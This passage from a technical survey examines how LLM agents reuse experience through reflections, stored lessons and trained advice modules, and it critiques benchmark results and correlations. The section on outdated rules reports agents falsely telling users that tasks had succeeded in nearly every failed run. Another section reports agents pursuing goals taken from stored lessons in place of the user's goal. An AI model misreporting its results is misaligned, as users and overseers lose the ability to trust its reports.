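| LeetCode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet: solved | 42.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |

Asking for different reflections clearly produced them, and DoT also solved more problems than Reflexion. Its lead on LeetCode was only three problems, but the gap was similar when averaged over three runs. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, DoT led by just one problem on HumanEval, solving 73.2% to Reflexion's 72.6%.

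DoT also tries several programs per round, while Reflexion tries one, which could explain some of the improvement. But Lingam and colleagues report that extra rounds barely helped Reflexion, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain all of it.

The other columns fit the diversity argument less well. LATS had more varied reflections than Reflexion but solved no more problems. DoT-bank solved more problems than DoT with reflections that were no more varied, so its advantage must have come from either the solved example or the second round of attempts at failed problems.

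Variety also helped a method that doesn't depend on reflections. Tree of Thoughts has a model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the promising ones. Lingam and colleagues applied it to Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. When they prompted GPT-4 for different next steps and showed it the steps it had already proposed, its accuracy rose from 69% to 82%.

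DoT-bank suggests that adding a retrieved example has little effect on the variety of reflections, and a more recent experiment had a similar result. In *CoMem*, Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B write ten sets of hypotheses about how an attempt at a HumanEval+ problem might fail. Giving the model related past cases barely changed the mean distance between the sets. The distance increased substantially only when they also trained the model to write hypotheses from such cases.

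Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether examples affect variety. It doesn't answer the main question, because the model predicted failures rather than acting, and no version used the same fixed cases for all ten sets.

### What the 0.76 correlation rests on

*ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different Yao from ReAct's) reports an average correlation of 0.76 between the diversity of an agent's reflections and its success. They ran Reflexion, DoT and DoT-bank on five benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and measured diversity as the mean pairwise cosine distance between reflections. Each benchmark therefore has only three data points, one for each method.

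A correlation from three points is very unreliable. If two normally distributed quantities were independent, three random points would give a correlation of 0.76 or higher more than a fifth of the time. An average over five benchmarks is better evidence than a single correlation, but the benchmarks are not five independent tests because they all use the same model and the same three methods.

The success rates from the same paper show another problem. The last row is a second set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages.

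| Benchmark | Reflexion | DoT | DoT-bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| MBPP | 58.7% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| MATH | 59.0% | 64.4% | 73.0% |
| HotpotQA | 71.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 78.7% | 66.7% | 80.3% |

DoT-bank came first every time, while DoT, which is designed to make reflections more varied, did worse than Reflexion on three of the five benchmarks. If DoT-bank also had the most varied reflections, the correlation between variety and success would tend to be high even if variety wasn't the reason DoT-bank did well. Yao, Chen and colleagues report that trajectories from similar problems often increased diversity, but Lingam and colleagues found nearly identical similarity scores for DoT and DoT-bank. The findings may differ because the two papers used different models and benchmarks.

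To show that variety itself helps, an experiment would need to keep the model, the examples and the number of attempts the same and change only how much the reflections differ. DoT comes closer to this than the correlation does, and its results are mixed.

### Variety needs relevance

Pushing a model to vary its attempts can also make each one worse. If the chance of a correct diagnosis falls from 30% to 10%, three independent diagnoses will include the real cause only $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$ of the time, slightly less often than one ordinary diagnosis would.

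Retrieval involves a similar trade-off. Examples picked at random are generally more varied than close matches, but ExpeL gained almost nothing on ALFWorld from randomly chosen successes. When Lingam and colleagues tested GPT-4o on HumanEval, similar examples did better than random ones whether the prompt contained one example or five, but only by one to four problems out of 164.

Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, studied the trade-off more closely. Their agents store lessons from earlier attempts and retrieve several for each new task. The researchers define relevance as the average similarity between the task and the retrieved lessons, and diversity as the negative of the average similarity between the lessons themselves. They combine the two in a score,

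$$Q = \text{relevance} + \lambda \cdot \text{diversity},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to variety. Three made-up sets of lessons show how the choice of $\lambda$ matters.

| Retrieved lessons | Relevance | Diversity | $Q$ at $\lambda = 0$ | $Q$ at $\lambda = 0.6$ | $Q$ at $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the best match | 0.80 | −0.90 | **0.80** | 0.26 | −1.00 |
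| Related but different | 0.72 | −0.60 | 0.72 | **0.36** | −0.48 |
| Mostly unrelated | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | **−0.10** |

The score favors near-copies if diversity has no weight, and lessons that have little to do with the task if it has too much. Shen, Zha and colleagues compared $Q$ with the improvement that the retrieved lessons produced on each test problem. The correlation was strongest at a $\lambda$ of about 0.6, which supports balancing relevance and diversity. But it was only 0.25, so the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much the lessons helped and can't reliably predict whether a particular set will be useful.

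Changing the size of the memory produced a similar pattern. The researchers grouped similar lessons and kept one from each group. The more lessons they kept, the more closely the retrieved ones matched the task. But performance peaked at an intermediate size, probably because the agent often retrieved several versions of the same lesson from the full memory. Shrinking the memory too far also lowered performance because it removed lessons the agent needed.

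The same study measured how context affects the uncertainty of a model's output. For a problem $x$, an output $Y$ and retrieved context $c$, the information gain is

$$I = H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid x, c),$$

the drop in entropy when the model sees the context. On mathematics problems, the average was 172 for relevant lessons and 97 for random ones. Even random lessons therefore made the output more predictable, which is the most direct evidence here that material in the context narrows what a model produces. But the estimate adds up uncertainty over the whole answer, and it closely tracked answer length, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of the drop may mean that the model wrote shorter answers, not that it considered fewer approaches.

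Examples are also meant to narrow an agent's choices somewhat. A new agent in a kitchen could try thousands of useless commands, and a good example steers it away from most of them. But the example could also steer it away from the action that would have worked.

Shen, Zha and colleagues arranged lessons in a concept tree to retrieve ones that are varied but still relevant. A model describes each lesson by topic, problem type and technique. The program then groups similar descriptions into broad branches and divides those into smaller ones. On WebShop, 1,135 records formed 8 broad topics and 44 smaller groups. For a new task, the program finds several of the closest groups and pools their lessons, and the model picks the ones that look most useful.

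Agents using the tree drew on more groups and did better than agents that retrieved the most similar lessons. The researchers credit a better balance between relevance and diversity, which is plausible. But the tree version also had a model choose among the candidates, while the simpler version used only similarity scores. Adding the same selection step to an ordinary list of lessons would show how much of the improvement came from the tree.

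## What is kept and lost when experience is written down as lessons?

An agent that reads a past trajectory may copy its wasted steps and mistakes along with its useful actions. A written lesson leaves out most of the episode, so there is less to copy. Researchers call writing such lessons distillation, a form of lossy compression in which a model drops the details of one episode so that the rest applies to more tasks. The web agent in *M²* (2026), for example, learns from records in which a model has replaced the names of particular products with "target items". Choosing which details to drop is difficult.

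### Three lessons from the same two runs

Suppose an agent has to cool a pan. On the first attempt, it searches countertops, cabinets and drawers until it runs out of steps. On the second, it tries the stoveburners, finds the pan on stoveburner 2, cools it in the fridge and finishes the task. A model comparing the two runs could write any of these lessons:

| Lesson | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|
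| The pan is on stoveburner 2. | Too specific. It saves time in this kitchen and misleads the agent in most others |
| Search thoroughly before giving up. | Too general. The failed run was already thorough, and the advice doesn't change where the agent looks |
| If you need a pan and can't see one, check the stoveburners before the cabinets and drawers. If there is none, try the countertops. | Helpful. It applies in many kitchens and includes a condition, an action and a fallback |

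Even the helpful lesson loses the exact commands. It also omits that it rests on a single success, so an agent reading it can't tell whether the pattern held in one kitchen or many. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes the general requirement that abstraction should remove incidental names and actions but keep the assumptions under which the episodes support the lesson.

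The lesson-writing prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) is meant to prevent lessons that are too specific or too vague. It instructs the model to generalize one-off names and numbers and to state a concrete check or action. If every attempt at a task failed, the model may write only a warning or a check.

Two systems from 2024 were designed to keep more than a bare rule. AutoGuide, by Fu, Kim and colleagues, ties each guideline to a situation and selects those that fit the agent's current one, so an agent looking for soap doesn't have to read guidelines about pans. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), by Wang, Mao and colleagues, turns successful runs into reusable procedures, such as the steps for finding an old order in an online shop. AWM has since become a common baseline.

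### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The memory starts empty and grows as the agent works through a series of tasks. Before each task, the program finds similar past tasks by comparing embeddings and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. A model then writes strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The program adds these to the memory without merging or deleting anything.

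The researchers tested the system on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes reported problems in real software. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Model | No memory | Retrieved trajectories | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
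| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | not tested | 38.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | not tested | 57.4 |

Lessons beat retrieved trajectories in every row, by 3 to 7 points, but ExpeL's agent did better on ALFWorld with trajectories than with lessons. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since websites and software projects vary much more than ALFWorld's six templates, and a copied command may not work at all. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that followed a trajectory from a different benchmark, ran incompatible commands and crashed. The agent solved the task when it was given an abstract lesson about first reading how the program would score its work.

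Warnings from failures seem to help too. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from successes and failures, a difference of only about six tasks. Adding failed runs to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because AWM stores procedures to follow and has no separate way to record what to avoid.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each task five times, so that the model could compare the attempts before writing lessons. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's WebArena score from 48.8% to 51.8%. The score counted only one attempt per task, so the extra attempts helped by improving the lessons, but they took several times as much computation.

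### Agentic Context Engineering

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE, the system presented in *Agentic Context Engineering*, to avoid a failure they call context collapse. They had seen it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model rewrites its entire memory after each task. During one run on AppWorld, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

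ACE stores a playbook of separate entries. An entry might hold a strategy, a fact about a tool, a common mistake or a piece of code, along with counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After each task, the model draws lessons from the attempt and then, under a separate prompt, turns them into a few proposed entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, and the program removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Because the model never rewrites the whole playbook, one bad update can't erase everything else.

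ACE's main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1 for everything, so its agent had no help from a stronger model, unlike ExpeL's agent. Each AppWorld figure below is the average of four scores, for single tasks and whole scenarios on a normal and a harder test set.

| Agent | AppWorld average |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.4% |
| ReAct with as many training examples as fit | 46.0% |
| ACE, practice with correct answers | 59.4% |
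| ACE, practice with feedback from running code only | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | 51.9% |
| ACE, learning during the test | 59.5% |

A simpler version of ACE, with no separate step for drawing lessons and only one pass through the practice tasks, still scored 55.1%. The playbook is long, but most of it stays the same from one request to the next, so the model's provider can reuse earlier computation. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse cut the cost of input tokens by 82.6%.

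Zhang, Hu and colleagues think some tasks don't need a long playbook. They expect HotpotQA to need only brief advice on finding and combining evidence, and suggest that a single reusable rule may be enough for Game of 24.

### ReMe and the 8B model that beat a 14B one

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReMe, which indexes lessons by situation, as AutoGuide does, and deletes those that don't seem to help. Each entry contains a situation, a lesson, keywords, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a list of tools. For example, when a user wants to buy a stock at the market price without naming a figure, one lesson is to look up the current price before placing the order. An agent without this lesson ordered Apple shares at an invented price of 190.50, but with the lesson it looked up the price and ordered at 227.16.

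The run behind this lesson shows a benefit and a danger of compression. In the version Cao and colleagues print, the agent looked up Tesla's price, 667.92, but then placed an order at 250. The lesson recommends the lookup and praises the run for using real-time data. That advice is sound, whereas an agent that copied the trajectory might have repeated the wrong order. But the lesson's account of the run is false, and a reader couldn't discover that from the lesson alone.

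To build the memory, the agent attempts each practice task eight times. A model examines the best and worst attempts and writes lessons from what worked, what failed and how the two differed. It then checks that each lesson is accurate and specific enough to act on. For a new task, the program retrieves the five lessons whose situations match it best, and a model can rewrite them as guidance for that task without changing the stored versions.

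The memory can also change during use. ReMe adds lessons from successful runs. After a failure, the agent may reflect and retry up to three times, and ReMe keeps the resulting lesson only if a retry succeeds. If the program has retrieved a lesson $f$ times and the agent succeeded on $u$ of those occasions, ReMe deletes it when

$$f \ge 5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{u}{f} \le 0.5.$$

The rule can penalize memories for hard tasks, as can the similar one that Xiong and colleagues used for trajectories. For example, this rule would delete a lesson that doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%.

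Cao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 168 AppWorld tasks and 150 tasks from BFCL-V3, where the agent calls functions over several turns of conversation. The table shows averages over the two benchmarks. The last column counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

| Model | Memory | Average success per attempt | Solved in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.7% | 46.2% |
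| | ReMe, fixed after practice | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| | ReMe, updated during use | 34.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 35.6% | 54.7% |
| | ReMe, updated during use | 44.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 40.9% | 61.5% |
| | ReMe, updated during use | 49.1% | 70.0% |

The paper's best-known claim, that the 8B model with memory beat the 14B model without it, holds only over four attempts, and by 0.4 points. Per attempt, the 8B model was 0.7 points behind. It was behind on both measures when its memory was fixed rather than updated during the test. The 14B model with ReMe is a better example of memory making up for size, because it beat the 32B model without memory by 3.8 points per attempt and 2.2 points over four attempts.

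The choice of which runs to learn from mattered more than how the lessons were indexed. On BFCL-V3, the 8B model succeeded on 40.3% of attempts without memory. Its success rate was 40.8% when ReMe added lessons from every new run and 44.3% when ReMe used only successful runs. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failed run often contains too little information to show what went wrong. Indexing a fixed memory by situation gave 44.5%, compared with 44.0% for indexing by the original task description. When the 32B model wrote the lessons, the 8B model's score rose to 47.8%, much as GPT-4's lessons had helped ExpeL.

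### Do these systems need hand-picked demonstrations?

ReasoningBank, ReMe and ACE mostly don't need people to supply example trajectories. ReasoningBank starts with an empty memory, and ReMe fills its memory from the agent's own practice. ACE builds on the standard ReAct agent for AppWorld, so it inherits any example in that agent's prompt, but people don't have to supply trajectories for its playbook.

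The models could already solve some tasks unaided, as in the AppWorld experiment by Gupta and colleagues. People still write the detailed prompts that describe a good lesson. ReMe also needs practice tasks and a program that scores the attempts, which can be harder to provide than a few demonstrations.

### Repeated rewriting

Context collapse can destroy a memory in one step, but gradual rewriting can also do serious damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had it write lessons from the correct solutions. GPT-5.4 could still solve every puzzle when it wrote from all the solutions at once, but when it revised its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round.

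The fall from 100% may exaggerate the damage, because a model solves some puzzles by luck in any one run. A larger test, on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could sometimes solve, gives a fairer estimate. The model's average score still fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten, even though every lesson came from a correct solution.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what the model could see or do at each update.

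| Update rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step, but in these figures forbidding it gained about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons from the model as well gained another 20. A model that sees its earlier lessons apparently carries their errors into new ones. Even the best way of writing lessons did worse than keeping the solutions.

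Some lessons did harm because they left out the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled agents that had to clean the object first. On WebShop, AWM scored 0.64 with 8 stored examples but only 0.20 with 128, and 0.20 was also its score with no memory. One procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and deleting that procedure improved the results.

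ACE's small edits did not fully solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared it with simply putting all the trajectories in the context. These are the ALFWorld success rates, with ACE learning without correct answers:

| Model | No memory | All trajectories | ACE | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% |

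Exact examples work especially well on ALFWorld, which makes it a hard test for lessons. On AppWorld, lessons had mixed results. Claude Haiku 4.5 got its best score, 74%, with ACE, compared with 70% for the best set of trajectories. With GPT-5.4-mini, ACE scored 52%, no better than using no memory.

Stronger models also declined when they managed their own lessons. GPT-5.5 started at 78% on new puzzles, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so it kept some of the benefit. Measuring from the peak makes any decline look larger, because the peak is partly luck. But two other models lost 22 points each, which is too much to dismiss as chance.

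An agent that kept the original episodes alongside the lessons could at least repair such damage. When agents could choose whether to keep, delete or summarize each episode, they usually kept it, and they generally solved more puzzles than agents forced to summarize every time.

### Lessons from misjudged runs

A lesson can also be wrong from the start because the agent misjudged the outcome. If an agent buys the wrong product and the judge marks the purchase as a success, the agent stores a lesson that recommends repeating the mistake. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct verdicts. The agent did about as well with a judge that was 70% accurate as with one that was 90% accurate, and best with perfect verdicts.

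That result is encouraging, but random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones. A real judge may repeatedly accept the same kind of plausible mistake, and the resulting lessons would be consistent with each other.

ACE's results on financial documents show that learning without correct answers can help on one task and hurt on another. On FiNER, where the model assigns accounting labels to items in financial reports, practice with correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%. Practice without them raised it only to 71.1%, and learning during the test without them lowered it to 67.3%. On Formula, a test of financial calculations, learning during the test without the answers raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5%. This may be because a failed calculation is easier to notice than a wrong label.

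*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) proposes a more cautious procedure. One model summarizes the run but cannot change the memory, and it is told to treat the run as partial evidence, not as the truth. A separate curator, which can investigate the environment, decides what to store.

### Rules that have gone out of date

A correct lesson can become wrong when the environment changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task and mail services and then changed one detail without warning. For instance, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so an agent that had learned the old name would create a meeting with no participants and tell the user it had succeeded.

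The tests used six models, on tasks that the agent could rarely complete without its earlier experience. When the agent had the full earlier conversation, its success rate was 53 percentage points lower with out-of-date experience than with valid experience. The loss was 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on its own notes, on excerpts retrieved from them, or on notes with a reusable script. Outdated notes did less harm than an outdated full record even though 60% to 73% of the memory files contained the outdated detail. Agents with notes searched the current documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the smaller loss.

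Labeling a memory file with the service's version reduced the loss only from 27 to 20 points. Putting the current documentation next to the file reduced it to 10. In tests with the full conversation, the most reliable fix was to make the agent read back what it had saved. This raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% when the documentation left out what a value meant. It also more than doubled the number of model calls.

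ReMe's deletion rule would eventually remove an outdated lesson if the program could detect that the tasks were failing. An agent judging its own work might never detect this. In the main experiment, the agents reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs when the documentation was complete.

### When lessons make no difference, or do harm

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of written lessons. It studied skills, which are documents of step-by-step instructions that an agent loads before a task. Five models wrote skills from the practice runs of six agents in five kinds of work, for 150 combinations in all. The skills improved performance in 75% of cases and lowered it in 25%. On ALFWorld they lowered it in 14 of 30 cases, though most of those losses were under 3 points and some may be noise.

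A model that was good at a task was not necessarily good at writing instructions, or skills, for it. GPT-5.4 was the strongest agent on spreadsheet tasks without skills, but it wrote the least useful skills. Its own skill raised its score by 4.3 points, while one written by the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised it by 14.7. Huang and colleagues used their findings to write a guide for models that write skills, and report that the guide improved the skills and made harmful ones much less common.

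*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports a null result for cybersecurity agents, which succeeded in 35 of 45 trials without skills and 37 of 45 with lessons from experience. The most comprehensive set of skills raised success by 8.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. That set also used about 61 times as many instruction tokens as the version without skills.

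An agent may benefit from being given lessons without following them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who had found that corrupting ExpeL's lessons had little effect, ran the same test on ReasoningBank with WebArena tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when they removed the lessons. But when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, its success rate barely fell and sometimes rose. ReasoningBank supplies no trajectories, so the agent couldn't have been relying on those instead. Some of the benefit must have come from something other than the advice, perhaps the format of the prompt.

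With lessons, the agent failed some tasks that it had solved without them. On the shopping site, 45% of these failures with Gemini came from distraction, where the agent pursued a goal that the lessons suggested instead of the user's. In another 32%, it relied on a page layout or procedure that didn't match what was on the screen. In the rest, it jumped to a conclusion, for example by assuming that an item existed without checking. With Qwen3-32B, distraction caused 79% of these failures.

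## What changes when experience is trained into a model?

Training puts experience into a model's weights instead of the agent's prompt. In much of this research, the trained model is a separate, smaller one that writes advice for the agent. The agent still reads text, but the smaller model writes it for each task, including tasks unlike any it was trained on.

### Training for accurate reflections

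A reflection is most useful when it identifies the cause of a failure, but models often miss the cause. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HotpotQA. An agent had to name the Teen Titans spinoff series in which a certain actress had voice roles. It answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", but only the second is a spinoff. In its reflection, an untrained model advised the agent to repeat much the same searches. After training, the model concentrated on finding the spinoff, though it still didn't point out that the answer had one title too many.

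Retroformer trains LongChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write reflections for an agent whose weights stay fixed, either GPT-3 or GPT-4. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If $G_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, the reward for the reflection $y_i$ that follows it is

$$r(x_i, y_i) = G_{i+1} - G_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the record of the failed attempt. On HotpotQA, the score measures how closely the words in the answer match those in the correct one. The answer with both titles scores 0.75. A reflection that leads to the correct answer therefore earns 0.25, and one that leads to the same wrong answer earns nothing. The agent runs at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly repeatable, so any change in the score is mostly due to the reflection.

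To collect training data, the researchers had a model write two reflections on a failed attempt, and the agent retried the task with each. Before training, 1,084 of the 3,383 reflections collected on HotpotQA, about a third, raised the score. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which of two reflections would work better, and used its predictions as the reward for training the first. At test time, the first model writes several reflections and the second picks one.

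These are the success rates with GPT-3 as the agent:

| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no retries | 34% | 63% | 33% |
| Reflexion, one retry | 42% | 77% | 35% |
| Retroformer, one retry | 48% | 98% | 34% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50% | 84% | 35% |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

Retroformer's improvement on ALFWorld is large, and the researchers had collected only 523 training reflections for that benchmark. The evidence from the other two benchmarks is weaker. Each test used 100 tasks, and after four retries Retroformer led Reflexion by four questions on HotpotQA and one purchase on WebShop. Some of the gain may also come from Retroformer choosing the best of several drafts, since Reflexion writes only one.

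### ParamMem: training for varied reflections

ParamMem is designed to make reflections more varied rather than more accurate. Yao, Chen and colleagues cite the 0.76 correlation between reflective diversity and success as their motivation.

The researchers first create pairs of tasks and reflections. They give GPT-4o-mini a programming problem and ask it for likely mistakes and flawed programs that illustrate them. A hand-made example in the prompt shows the format, using a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. One of its warnings is not to remove duplicates, because the function would then never compare equal numbers.

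They then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,200 such pairs using LoRA. Roughly half the problems came from an existing collection, and GPT-4o-mini generated the rest. Given a new problem, the trained module writes its own list of likely mistakes.

These pairs contain no record of the agent's own attempts. The weights store GPT-4o-mini's predictions about how programs go wrong, which count as "experience" only in a loose sense. For questions that need several Wikipedia passages, the training data break each question into entities, relations and smaller questions, and don't describe mistakes. The hand-made example for this format includes the final answer, so the module may also give the agent a guess at the answer.

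The agent that uses ParamMem is called ParamAgent. On attempt $k$, it receives the task $x$, its own earlier reflections $r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}$ and a newly sampled note $g_k$ from the module:

$$g_k \sim q_\phi(g \mid x), \qquad y_k \sim p_\theta(y \mid x,\ g_k,\ r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}).$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the module, $p_\theta$ is the agent's model and $y_k$ is the agent's answer. A second version, ParamAgent-plus, also retrieves trajectories from a bank $\mathcal{B}$ of tasks that the agent has already solved:

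$$y_k \sim p_\theta(y \mid x,\ g_k,\ r_1, \dots, r_{k-1},\ \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{B}, x)).$$

ParamAgent-plus returns to the tasks that ParamAgent failed and tries them again with these examples, as DoT-bank does.

The module receives only the task, not the failed attempt, so its notes differ between attempts only because sampling is random. The temperature is 0.2 for the first attempt and 1.0 for later ones, which makes the later notes more varied.

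One MBPP problem, finding the difference between two lists, shows how varied reflections can help. Reflexion kept returning to the way its program used sets and converted them to lists, and never solved the problem. ParamAgent's reflections were more varied. Some seem irrelevant, such as a suggestion to check that the lists contain only integers. But another recommended dropping sets and building the result in the original order, and ParamAgent found a correct solution.

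### ParamMem's results

The table gives scores with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent. The agent could try each task up to five times under every method except the single attempt, and DoT-bank gave it a second round on the tasks it failed.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Reflexion | Retroformer | DoT-bank | ParamAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 59.2% | 76.2% | 67.7% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| MBPP | 47.6% | 58.7% | 42.8% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
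| MATH | 48.2% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| HotpotQA | 57.7% | 71.3% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.3% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 88.7% |

ParamAgent came first on four of the five benchmarks, without the second round that DoT-bank had. It beat DoT-bank by only five or six problems out of 164 on HumanEval, but by a wider margin on the two sets of Wikipedia questions.

On MATH, ParamAgent scored five points lower than DoT-bank. A worked solution to a similar problem is probably more useful on this benchmark than a list of pitfalls. ParamAgent-plus, which supplies both, scored 75.5%. With two weaker models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-1.5B, Retroformer had the best MATH scores, about 5 and 7 points ahead of ParamAgent-plus, so training for accuracy can work better than training for variety.

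Retroformer scored lower on MBPP than a single attempt did with each of the three models. Yao, Chen and colleagues suggest that its training data didn't match the test problems, which made it overfit. Their version of Retroformer may also have been poorly tuned.

ParamMem needs little training data. The researchers sorted the programming examples into clusters and drew 500 from across them. With a module trained on this sample, ParamAgent scored 81.7% on HumanEval, solving only two fewer problems than with the full set. On MBPP it scored 65.0%, about the same as DoT-bank.

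The source of the training data mattered more on HumanEval than on HotpotQA. On HumanEval, ParamAgent scored 82.9% with examples written by GPT-4o-mini, but 78.0% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own. Its lead over Reflexion shrank from 6.7 points to 1.8, or three problems. As with ExpeL's lessons, much of the benefit on this benchmark came from a stronger model. On HotpotQA, ParamAgent's lead over Reflexion fell from seven points to five.

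A small module can also help a much larger agent, but less reliably. With Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent and Llama-3.1-8B as the module, ParamAgent scored 79.7% on HotpotQA, below Reflexion's 82.3%, while ParamAgent-plus scored 85.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a 30-billion-parameter module worked better than the 8-billion-parameter one, raising ParamAgent to 64.7% and ParamAgent-plus to 68.0%. Reflexion scored 62.0%.

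All of these notes add to the prompt. On HumanEval, ParamAgent used about 19 times as many prompt tokens as a single attempt, compared with 9 times for Reflexion and 25 times for DoT-bank. On MBPP, it used 86 times as many as a single attempt, the most of any method compared. Training a module doesn't necessarily shorten the agent's prompt, because the module's output still goes into it.

### CoMem: a trained model that reads past cases

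ParamAgent-plus puts a retrieved trajectory and a note from the trained module in the same prompt, but neither affects the other. *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, October 2026) instead gives the retrieved cases to the trained model, which uses them to predict how an attempt may fail.

The training data come from the agent's own attempts at practice tasks. The base model tries each task up to three times, reflecting after each failure. CoMem discards tasks that the model solves on the first try, because they provide no mistake to learn from. If a later attempt succeeds, CoMem stores the failed solution, the reflection and the repaired solution as a success. If every attempt fails, it stores the last one and its reflection as a failure. On MATH, Qwen3-8B produced 1,359 such successes and 1,374 failures.

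For each training task, the program finds the five most similar successes and the five most similar failures, then draws one of each, favoring closer matches. The base model reads this pair and lists ways an attempt at the training task might go wrong, which the researchers call failure hypotheses. After discarding generic advice, they fine-tune a copy of the base model with LoRA to write such lists from a task and a pair of cases.

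On a new task, the program draws eight pairs and the trained model writes one list from each. The agent sees the first list before its first attempt, so it may avoid a mistake without having to make it first. Each retry uses the next list, along with the agent's own reflections. If five attempts fail, the agent gets up to five more, with a solved test problem as an example.

In one HumanEval+ problem, a function must remove every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The agent's first program kept one copy of the 2. One of CoMem's hypotheses was that a program should not judge how often a number occurs from its first appearance. After failing, the agent wrote in its reflection that the program should count every number before filtering the list, and the repaired version passed. With ParamMem, the agent kept writing in its reflections that each number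 should appear once, which is the wrong task.

### Where CoMem's variety comes from

Let $R$ be a pair of retrieved cases, $h$ a list of hypotheses and $G_\phi$ the trained model. The probability of a given list is a mixture over the pairs that the program might draw:

$$p(h \mid x) = \sum_R \Pr(R \mid x)\, G_\phi(h \mid x, R).$$

Lists can vary because the model samples different text from the same pair, or because the program draws a different pair. A standard identity separates the two contributions:

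$$H(h \mid x) = H(h \mid x, R) + I(h; R \mid x).$$

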